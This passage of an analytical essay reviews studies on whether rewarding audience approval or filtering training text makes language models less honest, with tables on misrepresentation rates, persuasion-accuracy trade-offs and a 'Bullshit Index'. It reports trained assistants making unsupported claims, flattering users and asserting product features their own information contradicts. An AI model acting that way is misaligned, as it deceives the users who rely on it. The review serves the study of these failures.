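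In one version, the researchers trained each model to imitate its own winning messages. In the other, they also trained it to predict what audience members thought of the two messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages against their sources. The table shows the share GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and audience's thoughts |
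|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary highlights a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate on the same task fell, and the average for the two models rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%.

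Success with the audience doesn't fully explain the increases either. After training on winning sales pitches, Qwen beat its earlier self only 50.08% of the time, but its rate of misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from any extra training on a model's own writing. Such a control matters because even training on ordinary web pages lowered a model's scores in the Brain Rot study.

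The audience's taste seems to resemble real people's. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

El and Zou measured claims that the source did not support. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78, which is unsupported but not clearly false. The models were given the source, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for these claims than it would be in a test of memory. But the study did not measure the models' beliefs, and a model can invent a detail without representing it as false.

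### Persuasion and accuracy

In the largest study of this trade-off, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change the participants' minds. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

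The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this moved participants' opinions a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

Two versions of GPT-4o differed much more. The version from March 2025, a month before the withdrawn update, was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so the comparison can't show that rewards for user approval were responsible.

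The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by making more claims, and those claims were less often correct. When the researchers told the March version to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than a means of persuasion. If so, a reward that checked facts could recover some of the lost accuracy without making the model much less persuasive.

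Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test whether the models represented their false claims as false.

### When statements and beliefs come apart

One experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), did measure beliefs. It used a simulated shop in which an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the price. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or doesn't settle the question. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B said the product had the feature, before and after training with feedback on customers' immediate satisfaction.

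| Assistant's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to a statement being true. They then compared $p$ with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 if it called the statement true and 0 if it called it false:

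$$\text{Bullshit Index}=1-|\text{corr}(p,y)|.$$

An index near 0 means that a model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are nearly unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because the index measures indifference to truth, not lying. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, so it had mostly stopped reporting what it knew.

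This is the best evidence here that rewarding approval can make a model less honest, though the setting was extreme. Customers rated the assistant before they could find out whether its claim was true, so they couldn't give it a lower rating for a pleasing falsehood. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, with AI assistants in 100 roles, misleading language such as empty rhetoric and unsupported claims became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common.

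The measure of belief also has a weakness, because the training used shopping conversations but the researchers measured belief with multiple-choice questions. Part of the gap could exist because the training changed how the model talks to customers but not how it answers those questions. But when the product lacked the feature, the assistant had that fact in its instructions and still usually claimed that the product had the feature.

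### From rewards to filters

A filter applies much less pressure than a reward because it selects only once, from texts that people have already written. During reward training, the model writes new answers, training shifts it towards the ones the reward favours, and the updated model writes the next batch. Suppose that 20% of texts are pleasing but misleading, and that each round is 1.4 times as likely to keep one of these as any other text. One round raises their share to 26%, and ten rounds raise it to 88%. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

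A reward can also depend on how a model answers a particular user. A web page can contain flattery of readers in general, but it is written before the model's users talk to it, so votes on pages can't directly select for sycophancy towards those users. Votes might select for it indirectly in discussion threads, where a reply that agrees with the original poster may win more votes than one that disagrees.

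The two methods also compare different things. A preference model compares answers to the same question, so much of the difference between them is in how well they please the reader. A filter such as DCLM's compares pages on all subjects, and much of its selection is based on format and topic.

Experiments that train a model to imitate selected text resemble filtering more closely. One version of the experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* works like a filter on the model's own writing, keeping the more popular of two texts and training the model to predict it. Unsupported claims rose in five of that version's six comparisons.

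Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The training did not make the models significantly more persuasive, but it raised their share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Some of the conversations may have come from stronger models, which could explain the gain in accuracy. Even so, the result shows that training a model to imitate text selected for persuasiveness doesn't have to make it less accurate.

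Imitation can also be enough to make a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* with 835 Americans, who each read texts on ten political issues. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused requests to write more persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer, among arguments for the same claim, those that had changed people's minds more.

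Learning to imitate persuasive arguments increased the average change in readers' opinions from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The last stage raised it to 0.185, which was not a significant gain. But the preferred arguments came from the collection the model had already imitated, so there may have been little left to learn. The study measured only changes in opinion, so it can't show whether the more persuasive texts were less accurate or less honest.

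This result supports part of the worry about filters, since ordinary next-word training on persuasive text can teach a model to persuade. But the researchers made ten training passes over a narrow collection of arguments. A pretraining corpus is far more varied, and the quality classifiers that model builders use select for persuasiveness only loosely, if at all.

### Can later training restore honesty?

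One could argue that a corpus's influence on honesty hardly matters, because post-training comes last and can override it. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that the two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, then post-training alone lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Post-training can also help, as when it raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA. Even ordinary preference models favoured the correction on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested.

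Builders can also change the reward by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, as Shapira and colleagues propose. In the earlier example, where agreement scored 1 point more, a penalty of 1 cancels the advantage and returns the share of agreeing answers to its starting value of 20%. This is the smallest penalty that stops the reward from increasing sycophancy, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model already had. With a penalty of 3 and $\beta=1$, the share would fall to about 3%.

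Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows which of the users' beliefs are false.

Attempts to fix preference models have had mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their models on examples in which the worse answer was also longer, vaguer or more flattering. Average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4% because the models now penalised flattering answers more than people did.

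OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that such corrections may need continual maintenance. The model's main reward had limited sycophancy until other changes weakened that reward's influence. OpenAI addressed the immediate problem by changing the model's instructions and restoring an earlier version, so the episode doesn't show how well further training would have worked.

None of these studies trained a model specifically for honesty and then compared its statements with its beliefs. Such training would probably counter the effects of rewards better than those of filters. In the simulated shop, the model still largely represented the facts correctly, so rewarding it for reporting them could plausibly restore its honesty. But if a filter has taught a model that broken mirrors bring bad luck, rewarding it for saying what it believes will make it repeat the myth more reliably. Correcting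 the belief requires a reward for accuracy, and therefore a rater who knows the myth is false.
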